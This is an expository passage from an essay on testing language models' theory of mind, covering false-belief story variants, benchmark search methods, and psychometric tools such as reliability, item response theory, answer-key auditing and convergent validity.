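In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) turned Ullman's alterations into a dataset and tested newer models on it. On unexpected-transfer stories, GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the standard version and 0% when the containers were transparent. The older davinci-002 did better on the transparent version, scoring 66.7%. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models rely on shallow rules of thumb. If GPT-4 did follow a rule, it was not simply to name the original place, because it scored 83.3%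 on stories in which someone tells the character about the move.

Both of these studies assumed that people would find the altered stories easy. Strachan and colleagues tested this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), and Hu and colleagues report that people also did worse on the altered versions, though the models did worse still. Shapira and colleagues propose that a model which fails even one theory of mind task does not have theory of mind in general, but many people would fail by that rule. The result still does not show that the models are equal to people, since the alterations hurt the models' performance more.

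### Finding the step that fails

To answer correctly in the story with the transparent container, a reader has to infer that the contents are visible, that the person reading the label will also see them, and that she will recognise them. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) spelled out these steps in fourteen stories and had GPT-4 answer each version twenty times. The model had to choose between two foods, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

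| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |

The 20% in the second row counts against the popular excuse that GPT-4 failed only because it did not connect "transparent" with being able to see inside. If that were the reason, the added words should have helped. Keller and Eisenmann suggest that models make these errors because they have read about transparent bags but never seen one. They may be right, but GPT-4 went wrong after understanding the word, at the step from looking at something to recognising it.

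Two of the added sentences are controls. The sentence about recognising the label differs from the most successful sentence by a word or two, so neither the longer story nor the greater distance between the label and the question explains the rise to 90%. The sentence about visualising the contents also mentions the character's mind, but it produces only part of that rise.

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing something more sophisticated than matching patterns, because their additions did not make the stories any more like the familiar ones. That seems fair, but a sentence saying that the character recognises what is inside nearly gives the answer away. To work out that someone who looks at ice cream now knows it is ice cream, GPT-4 has to infer a mental state from what she does, which is the ability under test. Pi and colleagues accept this, and say that anyone with a robust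 theory of mind should be able to make such inferences. Their study therefore identified where GPT-4 went wrong, but did not show that the mistake was merely auxiliary.

### Stories chosen because a model fails them

In December 2024, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, automated the hunt for failures. Their program, ExploreToM, builds stories out of actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone something in private. After each action it updates a record of what every character knows, which supplies the right answers. It then looks for sequences of actions that a particular model handles badly, using a standard search method called A\*. The search gives each partial story $s$ the value

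$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s),$$

where $g(s)$ is the model's accuracy on questions about the story so far, and $h(s)$ is a penalty that grows if random continuations rarely produce the required numbers of characters and events. The program explores stories with low values first, and so it heads for those that the model gets wrong.

GPT-4o's lowest score on any kind of story was 9%, and Llama-3.1-70B's was 0%, out of eighteen scores for each model. On a random sample of belief questions about stories chosen to make the models fail, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama scored 57%.

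Selection alone can produce very low scores. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the story and of its other answers. The chance that it gets all four questions about a given story wrong is $0.4^4 \approx 2.6\%$, but someone who tries fifty stories has a 73% chance of finding at least one where it gets all four wrong. The 9% and 0% figures are useful as measures of how badly a model does in its worst cases, but they are not estimates of how often it misjudges beliefs.

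A better clue comes from questions that have the same answer for every character, such as where Anne is when everybody can see her. These require a model to keep track of events but not of differing beliefs. GPT-4o got only 37% of them right, compared with 58% of the questions on which the characters differ. Much of its trouble was therefore in following the story, although the search may have favoured stories confusing in this way. A human check confirmed 99% of the program's answers, so the stories were not badly written.

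All these results are about models from 2024 or earlier, which are now mainly of historical interest. *A T-o-M test*, an informal forum post, reports that Claude 3 Opus already completed the transparent-bag story correctly with "popcorn", while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 answered "chocolate". The strongest models of late 2026 may well pass all of Ullman's stories, which have been online for nearly four years.

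In *OmniToM*, which is more recent and uses a harder task, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) had models list what every character in a story believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. The best F1 score, which penalises both omitted beliefs and wrongly included ones, was 61.6%. Writing such a list is itself demanding, and a model can also lose points for disagreeing with the reference lists, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. But the models also had to list the story's facts in the same format, and they did worse when they had to assign those facts to characters as beliefs. The format alone is therefore unlikely to explain their errors.

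### Refusing to commit

A cautious model can also look like one that does not understand. Strachan and colleagues tested GPT and LLaMA2 models on false beliefs, irony, indirect requests, misdirection and faux pas, and compared them with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on most of these tests but poorly on faux pas. In a typical faux pas story, a guest tells the hosts that she likes all cakes except apple pie, without realising that they have made her one. The test asks whether she knew. GPT-4 tended to reply that the story did not say, and the scoring rule counted this as wrong.

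The researchers then asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know, and GPT-4 no longer had difficulty. A model that always chose "did not know" would also pass this version, so they also used the stories that had shown how readily LLaMA2 said people did not know something. They concluded that GPT-4's low score came from excessive caution. The same kind of question had made LLaMA2 look better than it was and GPT-4 look worse.

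On another set of faux pas stories, Shapira and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 27%, less than it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. They point out that newer models are trained to hedge and sometimes answer a multiple-choice question with "both" or "none of the above". They do not accept this as an excuse, because they think a model with a robust theory of mind should do well however the question is asked. That is a sensible requirement for a useful chatbot, but it is too strict as a test of whether a model has the ability, since a person who says "I can't be sure she didn't know" has understood the situation.

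### From watching a scene to reading about it

Wimmer and Perner's children could look wherever they liked, while a language model gets only the details that a writer chose to mention, and readers tend to assume that each one matters. Someone looking at a transparent bag of popcorn would hardly care about its label. Ullman's version gives the label its own sentence and makes reading it the last thing Sam does, which suggests that the label will affect what she believes. A reader might even suppose that Sam now expects chocolate-flavoured popcorn.

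A single word can have the same effect. In one of the stories from Shapira and colleagues, a hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label says "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label before she reads it. The right answer is that she believes the boss, but "confusingly" leads a reader to expect that someone, most obviously the engineer, will be confused.

Ullman's transparent version of the unexpected-transfer story has a similar problem. John comes back to a room where he can see the cat through a clear plastic box, and the story ends with the statement that he does not know what happened while he was away. This is true, since he did not see anyone move the cat, but a writer would also say it about someone who is about to look in the wrong place.

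Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why language models might be especially prone to such errors. People seldom write down the obvious, such as a character seeing popcorn and believing it is popcorn, so a model trained on their writing may be biased towards surprising endings. Training a model to be helpful may also encourage it to treat every detail in a prompt as important. The second suggestion would explain why GPT-4 did worse than davinci-002 on transparent containers, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not establish it.

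Acting the scene out would not necessarily give a purer test. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) argues for the written popcorn story because physical staging can add complications unrelated to working out what someone believes. Giving people the same written stories is probably more useful, since they then face the same misleading hints as the models. The comparison is still imperfect, because people who suspect a trick may be better at ignoring the hints.

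### One model, two scores

Changing the question format can also change a score, even if the stories stay the same. Van Duijn and colleagues found that GPT-3 did much worse on Sally-Anne stories than Kosinski had reported. They thought this was probably because they asked it open questions, while Kosinski had it complete sentences.

Shapira and colleagues asked models questions about social situations in more than one way. Davinci-003 scored 60% when it picked a lettered answer directly and 68% when it first reasoned step by step. Reasoning first lowered GPT-4's score from 79% to 72%.

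When a model works through a task in many steps, more of the set-up can affect its score. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use "harness" to mean the code that builds a model's prompts, processes its answers, keeps track of the task and calls other software. A model might score 60% on a reasoning test with a standard harness and 90% with one adapted to it.

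The 90% would show that, with the right support, the model can do most of the items it failed when it scored 60%, although the 60% alone might suggest that those items were beyond it. Whether the higher score is also the better measure of the model's own reasoning depends on what the support does. A harness that stores notes relieves memory and leaves the reasoning to the model, as paper does for someone doing long multiplication. If the harness breaks each problem into steps, the higher score partly reflects reasoning that the model didn't do.

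Shapira and colleagues have a similar worry about prompts that guide a model through a problem, and compare them to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people around it. Instructing the model to list everything Sam can see would probably raise its score on the transparent-bag story, but it would also reveal which part of the story matters, and noticing that is a large part of the task.

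### Making the excuse testable

Every test item demands something besides the ability it is meant to test, so a determined defender of the claim that a model has theory of mind could blame any failure on these other demands. No result could then count against the claim. This would be as unsatisfactory as axiomatic rejection, the position that language models cannot have theory of mind whatever they do.

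The excuse is respectable if it names a particular demand and predicts what will happen without it. Given paper, people who can multiply will solve 213 × 261. A program that only looks up stored products will still fail, because paper cannot supply a missing entry in its table. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list the demands of a test and design control conditions for them. Several kinds of control would help with false-belief stories:

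- Test the demand by itself. If a model does not know that people can see into a transparent bag, its failure on Sam's story says little about theory of mind. If it does know, the defender has to explain why it did not use the knowledge.
- Remove the demand without supplying the answer, and compare the result with an irrelevant change of the same length. Pi and colleagues' sentence about recognising the label is a good example of such a change.
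- Keep the demand but remove the mind. Psychologists do this with the false-photograph task, in which someone photographs an object and then moves it, and the child has to say where it is in the picture. The photograph is out of date in the same way as Maxi's belief, but nobody has to think about what anyone believes.
- Give the same items to people, with the same wording and time to reread. If attentive adults often fail, the item is a poor test of whether a model has an ability that we credit to adults.

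Suppose a model answers 95% of belief questions correctly in short false-belief stories and 40% in long ones, and a defender says that length alone explains the drop. If the model's accuracy on matching false-photograph questions also falls from 95% to 40%, the defender is probably right. If it falls only to 90%, length seems to account for about 5 of the 55 percentage points, and the defender needs another explanation for the other 50. This subtraction assumes that length makes both kinds of question harder by the same amount, so the photograph stories have to contain as many people, objects and movements as the belief stories.

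Someone who argues that a model has the ability despite its wrong answers can always propose a second explanation for them if the first fails, but has to test that one on new stories too. After several such explanations fail, the simplest one is that the model lacks the ability, or has it only in a fragile form.

How much it matters that a model failed for some reason other than lacking the ability depends on the purpose of the test. Hu and colleagues want scientific tests to isolate the ability, but accept that a developer may want the strictest possible test for a product that could cause emotional or physical harm. A hospital's patients may ramble, contradict themselves and mention details that turn out to be irrelevant. A model that then loses track of what they believe is unsuitable for working with them, even if it would have done well with a shorter story.

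## Reliability and the quality of single items

A double space that Ullman typed by accident once changed GPT-3.5's answer about what Sam loves eating. The spacing is irrelevant to Sam's tastes, so something other than an understanding of Sam must have influenced at least one of the two answers. Psychologists call such chance influences measurement error, and they have been developing ways to estimate it for more than a century.

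### True scores and errors

Classical test theory, the oldest approach, starts from a simple equation:

$$X = T + E.$$

Here $X$ is a test-taker's score, $T$ is the average score they would get over endless repetitions of the test, and $E$ is the error on this occasion. Psychologists call $T$ the true score, which is a little misleading because $T$ includes any consistent bias. If a bathroom scale always adds four kilograms, its true score includes those four kilograms. Likewise, a model that habitually names an object's original place has a higher true score on a test made up only of false-belief stories.

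Reliability is the share of the differences between scores that comes from differences in true scores. If errors are unrelated to true scores,

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(E)},$$

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the true scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 12 points, and the errors one of 4 points. The reliability is 144/160, or 0.90. Now keep only the best models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The reliability falls to 4/20, or 0.20, although the items and the errors are the same as before. A test can therefore be good at telling weak models from strong ones and nearly useless for ranking the strong ones.

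An unreliable score cannot be valid, because random error carries no information about theory of mind. As long as the error is unrelated to the other quantity, the correlation between a test score and that quantity cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. A reliability of 0.20 limits the correlation to about 0.45, and a reliability of zero means that differences in scores are entirely random error.

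Unreliability also hides relations between abilities. If two abilities have a true correlation of $\rho$, and researchers measure them with reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$, the correlation they can expect to see is

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho\sqrt{r_1 r_2}.$$

Psychologists call this attenuation. With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation is $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.44. Someone who had predicted a strong correlation from a nomological network might wrongly abandon that prediction. Dividing 0.44 by $\sqrt{0.3}$ recovers the 0.8, but this correction is only as accurate as the two reliability estimates. It also assumes that the errors on the two tests are unrelated. If both tests are multiple-choice and some models favour the first option, the shared error can push the observed correlation above the true one.

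### Asking again

Nobody can repeat a test endlessly, so psychologists estimate reliability in other ways, each of which has a rough equivalent for language models.

| Method | With people | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest | Give the same test again some weeks later | Run the same prompt several times |
| Parallel forms | Give a second version with equivalent items | Paraphrase the items, change the names or reorder the options |
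| Internal consistency | Check whether the people who do well on one item do well on the others | Make the same check across many models |

A person who takes a test twice may remember it, but a model normally starts afresh each time. How much its answers vary depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its test-retest agreement is almost perfect. That would have been true of Ullman's prompt with or without the double space. Parallel forms are usually a more informative check.

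People are not usually perfectly consistent across different versions of a question. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared models with people on survey questions, which have no right answers. People gave matching answers to paraphrased questions about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so 100% of the time. Reversing the options on a question about attention to politics lowered the share of people choosing the first category by 4.4 percentage points. The share fell by 10.6 points for a model from Mistral and hardly changed for one from OpenAI.

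The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. It takes its name from Lee Cronbach, who later wrote the classic paper on nomological networks with Meehl:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the scores on item $i$ across test-takers, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of their total scores. If scores on the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If the same test-takers tend to get all the items right, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum, and alpha approaches 1.

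Alpha also rises with the length of the test. If items have equal variances and an average correlation of only 0.1, ten of them give an alpha of 0.53 and forty give 0.82. A high alpha does not show what the items have in common. For example, a test might contain false-belief stories but no true-belief controls. If half the models tested always name the object's original place and the other half always name its current place, the first half get every item right and the second half get every item wrong. Alpha is then exactly 1, but what the test measures perfectly is which habit a model has.

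Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, ran reliability checks on the forty false-belief items that they took from Kosinski. (The study also goes by the title *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics*.) A model got credit for an item only if it answered both a question about the character's belief and a question about the facts. The researchers then swapped the two answer options and calculated a match rate, the share of items that a model got right both times or wrong both times. They tested nine models, all now of historical interest. Five of them show the range:

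| Model | Contents stories solved | Match rate | Transfer stories solved | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 0.95 | 85% | 1.00 |
| Llama3-70b | 100% | 1.00 | 85% | 1.00 |
| Mixtral-8x22b | 100% | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Llama3-8b | 45% | 0.30 | 15% | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7b | 40% | 0.40 | 5% | 1.00 |

Mistral-7b got 19 of the 20 transfer stories wrong with the options in either order, so its results were consistent but inaccurate. Llama3-8b was inconsistent on the contents stories, where swapping the options changed whether it answered correctly on 14 of the 20 items. If its 45% score is an average over the two orders, as seems likely from the figures, it solved only two items in both orders. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that such a score provides little evidence about theory of mind.

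A model that is nearly always right will often match itself by chance, so a high match rate is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If the model made random errors on 5% of the items each time, its expected match rate would be $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or about 0.90. For a model that is right 45% of the time, chance alone would give about 0.50. Llama3-8b's match rate of 0.30 is below that, which suggests that the order of the options directly affected its answers.

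The researchers also made a parallel form of each story by exchanging the label and the contents. On the contents stories, GPT-4's match rate was 1.00 and Llama3-8b's was 0.45. GPT-4 and Llama3-70b marked the open answers to a separate set of stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm. They agreed more than 85% of the time for every model, counting a difference of one point out of two as half an agreement. But both raters were also taking the test, and both got full marks. Two raters that learned from similar text may agree because they make the same mistakes.

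### How many items a test is worth

Rerunning the same forty stories cannot show how a model would do on other stories. For that, researchers treat the items as a sample from all the stories of their kind. If a model gets a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent items right, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 75% on 40 items has a standard error of about 6.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points, each way, from roughly 62% to 88%. GPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's 40 tasks, and a model that solved 65% of 40 other tasks could easily be just as good. Narrowing the interval to 3 points each way would take about 800 independent items.

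Items are often not independent. The 192 passages that Trott and colleagues gave to GPT-3 are sixteen versions each of twelve stories, and a model that loses track of Sean's box and basket in one version may well do so in others. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of versions of each story and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on two versions of the same story. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the design effect is $1 + 15 \times 0.2 = 4$, and the 192 passages are worth about 48 independent items. The 95% interval around GPT-3's score of 74.5% then widens from about 6 points each way to about 12.

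Writing more versions of the same stories would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.2, one story can never be worth more than $1/0.2 = 5$ independent items, so twelve stories would be worth at most 60, however many versions each has. Twenty-four stories in eight versions each would also make 192 passages but would be worth 80 independent items.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and researchers should calculate the actual value from the answers. It can even be slightly negative. For example, a model that always picks the place named last gets exactly eight of the sixteen versions of every story right, so it would score 50% on any set of stories built this way, with no uncertainty.

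### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports real figures for a test built from variants, though it does not test false beliefs. Its 544 prompts are tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They are grouped into 136 families of four, whose members differ in details such as names, word order or layout. Among the twelve best models, the correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20. At 0.20, the design effect is 1.6, so the 544 prompts give about as much information as 340 independent ones.

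Eighteen models answered every prompt six times. The five best were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers used the same answers to estimate how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it answered each of the four prompts in a family four times. The five best averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

Some fall was inevitable, because a model that was right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get sixteen in a row right only $0.97^{16} \approx 61\%$ of the time. The best models did much better than 61% because their errors were concentrated on the same prompts. Averaged over all eighteen models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on every try, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right.

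Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" to mean being right every time. In psychometrics, reliability means consistency, so a model that always fails the same prompts counts towards it as much as one that always passes them. Automating a routine task requires the first kind of reliability, and comparing the abilities of two models requires the second.

The researchers conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of the underlying capability, because the models got at least one of the sixteen answers right in almost every family. This standard is generous, since a model that guessed among four options would meet it 99% of the time. A model that can solve only one of the four prompts also gets credit for the whole family.

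In one family of spatial puzzles, fifteen of the eighteen models failed the same variant, giving wrong answers in 78 of 108 tries. The other three variants together produced 11 wrong answers in three times as many tries. The four prompts had passed a manual check that they followed the same logic, but the models' answers showed that they were not equivalent. Parallel forms for models are hard to write, and the only way to find out whether two forms are parallel is to test them on models.

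A prompt got into the benchmark only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it, so the 86% does not estimate how models do on everyday questions. It also does not show that models are less consistent than people. The human volunteers got 91% of the original prompts right, but each tried a prompt only once and none saw the variants.

### A curve for every item

A percentage correct gives every item the same weight, though some items separate strong test-takers from weak ones much better than others. Item response theory describes each item by a curve. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ gets an item right is

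$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

The average model usually has an ability of 0, and the standard deviation is 1. The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a model has an even chance of getting the item right. The discrimination $a$ is the steepness of the curve there. For an item with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, a model of ability 1 has a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or 82%. Changing the two parameters gives items that test designers would want to repair or drop:

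| Item | $a$ | $b$ | Weak model ($\theta = -1$) | Average model ($\theta = 0$) | Strong model ($\theta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 1.5 | 0 | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| Too easy | 1.5 | −4 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Uninformative | 0.1 | 0 | 48% | 50% | 52% |
| Probably wrongly keyed | −1.5 | 0 | 82% | 50% | 18% |

The last item has the wrong answer in its answer key, so the better a model is, the less often it gets the point.

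On a multiple-choice test even a very weak model is sometimes right. The three-parameter version adds a floor $c$ for this:

$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

With four options and $c = 0.25$, the weak model's chance of answering the useful item correctly rises from 18% to 39%, and the strong model's from 82% to 86%. For a false-belief story with two places, the floor $c$ may need to be below the guessing rate of 0.5, because young children do worse than guessing on such stories and a model may too.

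How much an item reveals also depends on the test-taker's ability. In the two-parameter version, an item provides $a^2P(1-P)$ of information about a test-taker. The useful item provides about 23 times as much information about an average model as about one with an ability of 3, which will almost certainly get it right. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that high discrimination helps most when an item's difficulty is close to the model's ability and makes only a modest difference when the two are far apart. So a test that measured the models of 2023 well may reveal almost nothing about those of 2026, even if every item is sound.

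### Finding the bad items

Researchers can look for bad items without fitting curves. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) measures how easy an item is by the share of models that get it right, and its discrimination by the correlation between the score on that item and the total score on all the others. For one item in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, this correlation was 0.84 across 66 models. For others it was near zero or negative. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, had a smaller share of poor items, though some remained after expert review. Many of its items were very easy for models released after June 2024.

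The same paper examined which models got which items right on a thousand simple deduction problems from the bAbI benchmark. For example, given that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, the model has to say what Emily is afraid of. The items fell into three groups that closely matched their correct answers. Almost all the answers in one group were "wolf", all those in another were "sheep", and most in the third were "mouse" or "cat". The models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, which a total score for "deduction" would have hidden.

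Land and Bikel (May 2026) searched for wrong answer keys on a larger scale in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, using 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some benchmarks tested knowledge or mathematics, and others asked which of several chatbot replies was better. They first removed the 8% of items that every ordinary model answered in the same way, because these cannot separate one model from another. They then used a four-parameter version of the curve, which adds a ceiling because even an excellent test-taker may make a mistake. For each item they fitted one curve with a ceiling of 100% and another with a ceiling of zero, which would mean that the strongest models almost never agree with the key. They flagged the item if the second curve fitted better.

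This method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4, using judgments from several strong models, classified 81% of them as having a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the items that were not flagged. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% of those with a clear best answer had wrong keys. In one, the reply keyed as better stated that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. Many errors came from mechanical rules for choosing the better reply, and others from older datasets that nobody had rechecked. The method flagged under 1% of the items from one mathematics benchmark but 32% of those in the hardest chat section of another benchmark.

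Wrong answer keys can also expose contamination. On the tests of chatbot replies, one reward model (a model that developers use to grade replies during training) agreed with 78% of the flagged keys, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suggest that the model may have seen the labels in training or been tuned too closely to these benchmarks. Nobody could detect this from its overall score, because agreeing with a wrong key earns a point.

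Because a language model did most of the judging, the 95% is less certain than a figure from human experts would be. But experts also find wrong answer keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible answers. A physicist who answered all 99 questions correctly would therefore score about 84%, and a model could score higher only by getting some of the physics wrong.

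Land and Bikel point out that the flagging method cannot distinguish a wrong key from a tempting wrong answer that strong models choose more often than weak ones. This limitation matters a great deal for theory of mind, as Shapira and colleagues' stories with transparent containers show. GPT-4 failed all the transparent transfer stories, while the older davinci-002 solved most of them. On a test made up mostly of standard stories, GPT-4 would count as the stronger model, and the transparent stories would look wrongly keyed. A designer who deleted every item with negative discrimination would delete the items that revealed GPT-4's mistake. In item response theory, ability is whatever most of the items measure, so someone has to read the flagged items before deleting any.

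### What are the models a sample of?

Alpha, discrimination and item curves come from comparing many test-takers. Psychologists can draw a sample of six-year-olds from a school register, but for language models, *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) says that getting a sample, let alone defining the population, is "far from straightforward". The population might be the models people use today, every model ever released, or every model someone could build with current methods, and an item's difficulty would differ between them. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which tested seventeen models, argues that language models do not meet the assumptions of factor analysis, a method that infers underlying abilities from correlations between scores.

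Models are also related, because they learn from much of the same text and companies release several variants of one model. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgements with people's across many published experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments, though different companies built them. *CogGym* interprets this as a sign that difficulty is largely a property of the task. Overlap in the models' training text could explain this pattern just as well, and two models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

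Land and Bikel left out models whose right and wrong answers were too similar to another's, but they accept that their 114 models still amount to fewer than 114 independent ones. If the 114 came from nineteen families of six, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the design effect would make them equivalent to about 33 independent models. This might not matter much for finding wrong answer keys. When Land and Bikel repeated the analysis with only 29 models, 90% of the 100 most suspicious items had wrong keys, compared with 98% for the full set and 71% for seven models.

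Model size also complicates item analysis in a way that has no parallel in testing people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* finds that parameter count predicts models' performance so well that an "ability" extracted from their scores can be little more than a proxy for size. An item with high discrimination may then just be one that large models get right.

The force of this objection depends on the claim. It does not apply to a standard error or a match rate, which requires only one model. A search for wrong answer keys can use whatever models are available, because people can check the flagged items afterwards. The objection is strongest against general claims about how abilities are organised in language models, since a different set of models might lead to a different conclusion.

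Researchers can test how much their results depend on which models they used. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recalculated the difficulty and discrimination of a thousand MMLU-Pro items across 122 models, leaving out one developer's models at a time. The estimates stayed fairly stable, so they did not depend heavily on any single developer's models. But this test would not reveal whether all the developers had trained on the same websites.

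## Whether different tests of one ability agree

A model could get the same score every day on a well-written false-belief test, and that score might still not predict how the model does on other tests of theory of mind. This would weaken any conclusion from the score that the model "has theory of mind", since the phrase covers much more than one kind of story. Psychologists expect scores on two tests of the same ability to agree at least roughly, which they call convergent validity. They also expect a test's scores to agree less with scores on tests of other abilities, which they call discriminant validity.

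### Two abilities and two methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a way of checking both that tests of the same trait agree and that tests of different traits don't agree too closely. They worried that two tests might agree only because they use the same method, as when a pupil who is good at spotting the right option does well on multiple-choice tests of both history and chemistry. They therefore proposed testing at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and looking at all the correlations together.

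Suppose a researcher gives a large group of models four tests, two of theory of mind and two of working memory. For each ability, one test has the model read a long story and answer in its own words, and the other consists of short multiple-choice questions. The correlations, which are invented, come out like this:

| | Theory of mind, stories | Working memory, stories | Theory of mind, multiple choice | Working memory, multiple choice |
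|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind, stories | (0.85) | | | |
| Working memory, stories | 0.35 | (0.80) | | |
| Theory of mind, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Working memory, multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are the reliabilities of the four tests. The correlations of 0.60 between the two theory of mind tests and 0.55 between the two working memory tests are the evidence of convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske wanted such correlations to be well above zero and higher than those between tests that share neither ability nor method (here 0.20 and 0.15). They also wanted them to be higher than the correlations between tests that share only a method (0.35 and 0.30), a harder condition that many of the published tests they examined did not meet.

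If the 0.60 were 0.25 and the 0.35 were 0.70, the researcher would have to conclude that the story tests measure skill with long stories more than theory of mind. A less obvious problem would arise if all six correlations were about 0.7. The two theory of mind tests would agree well, but each would agree just as well with the tests of working memory, so the researcher would have no reason to call what they measure "theory of mind" rather than "general competence".

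### Weak agreement in people

Psychologists have many tests of theory of mind besides false-belief stories. In the Strange Stories, someone says something that is not literally true, such as a white lie or a joke, and the test-taker explains why. In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, the test-taker looks at photographs of people's eyes and picks the word that best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. In another test, the test-taker watches two triangles move as if, for example, one were coaxing the other out of a room, and describes what is happening.

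Different tests of theory of mind agree poorly. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) reports an average correlation of only 0.089 between the Strange Stories and the Eyes test across 27 samples. Even false-belief tests sometimes fail to correlate with each other. *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood* (Warnell and Redcay, 2019) reports minimal correlations among a varied set of tests in preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults. In adults, the correlations ranged from −0.115 to 0.125.

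Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, gave 207 American students five measures of theory of mind. One was a demanding false-belief test in which students judged, for example, whether one character thought that Sam was wrong to think that another character wanted to trick Sam. The strongest correlation between any two measures was 0.27, between this test and the Strange Stories. None of the others was above 0.19.

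Discriminant validity looks no better. In the same study, the false-belief test correlated 0.25 with vocabulary, about as strongly as it did with the Strange Stories, and the Eyes test was more closely related to vocabulary than to any other theory of mind measure. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite longitudinal studies in which a child's vocabulary predicts false-belief scores better than age does. They also list several studies that failed to replicate the well-known finding that autistic children do worse on the Sally-Anne story, and argue that the tests' language demands are a likely reason when autistic people do score lower.

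### How much do the weak correlations show?

The tests may correlate weakly because they are unreliable. Random error lowers correlations, and Montgomery and colleagues found reliabilities of only 0.48 for the Strange Stories, 0.69 for the false-belief test and 0.31 for the Eyes test. Correcting for this raises the correlation between the Strange Stories and the false-belief test from 0.27 to about 0.47, which suggests a moderate relation. But the correlation between the Strange Stories and the Eyes test rises only from 0.08 to about 0.21, so those two tests still seem weakly related.

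Another reply is that adults find the tests too easy. If nearly everyone gets full marks, scores vary too little for the tests to correlate strongly. *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2024) reviewed 273 studies that used 75 measures, and found that these ceiling effects were common and evidence of reliability was scarce. It also notes that many of the tests came from research on children or clinical groups. Tests for comparing groups work best when scores vary little within each group, which makes them poorly suited to comparing healthy adults with one another. Low variation in scores may explain many of the disappointing results, but probably not those of Warnell and Redcay or Montgomery and colleagues, whose participants' scores varied widely on every test.

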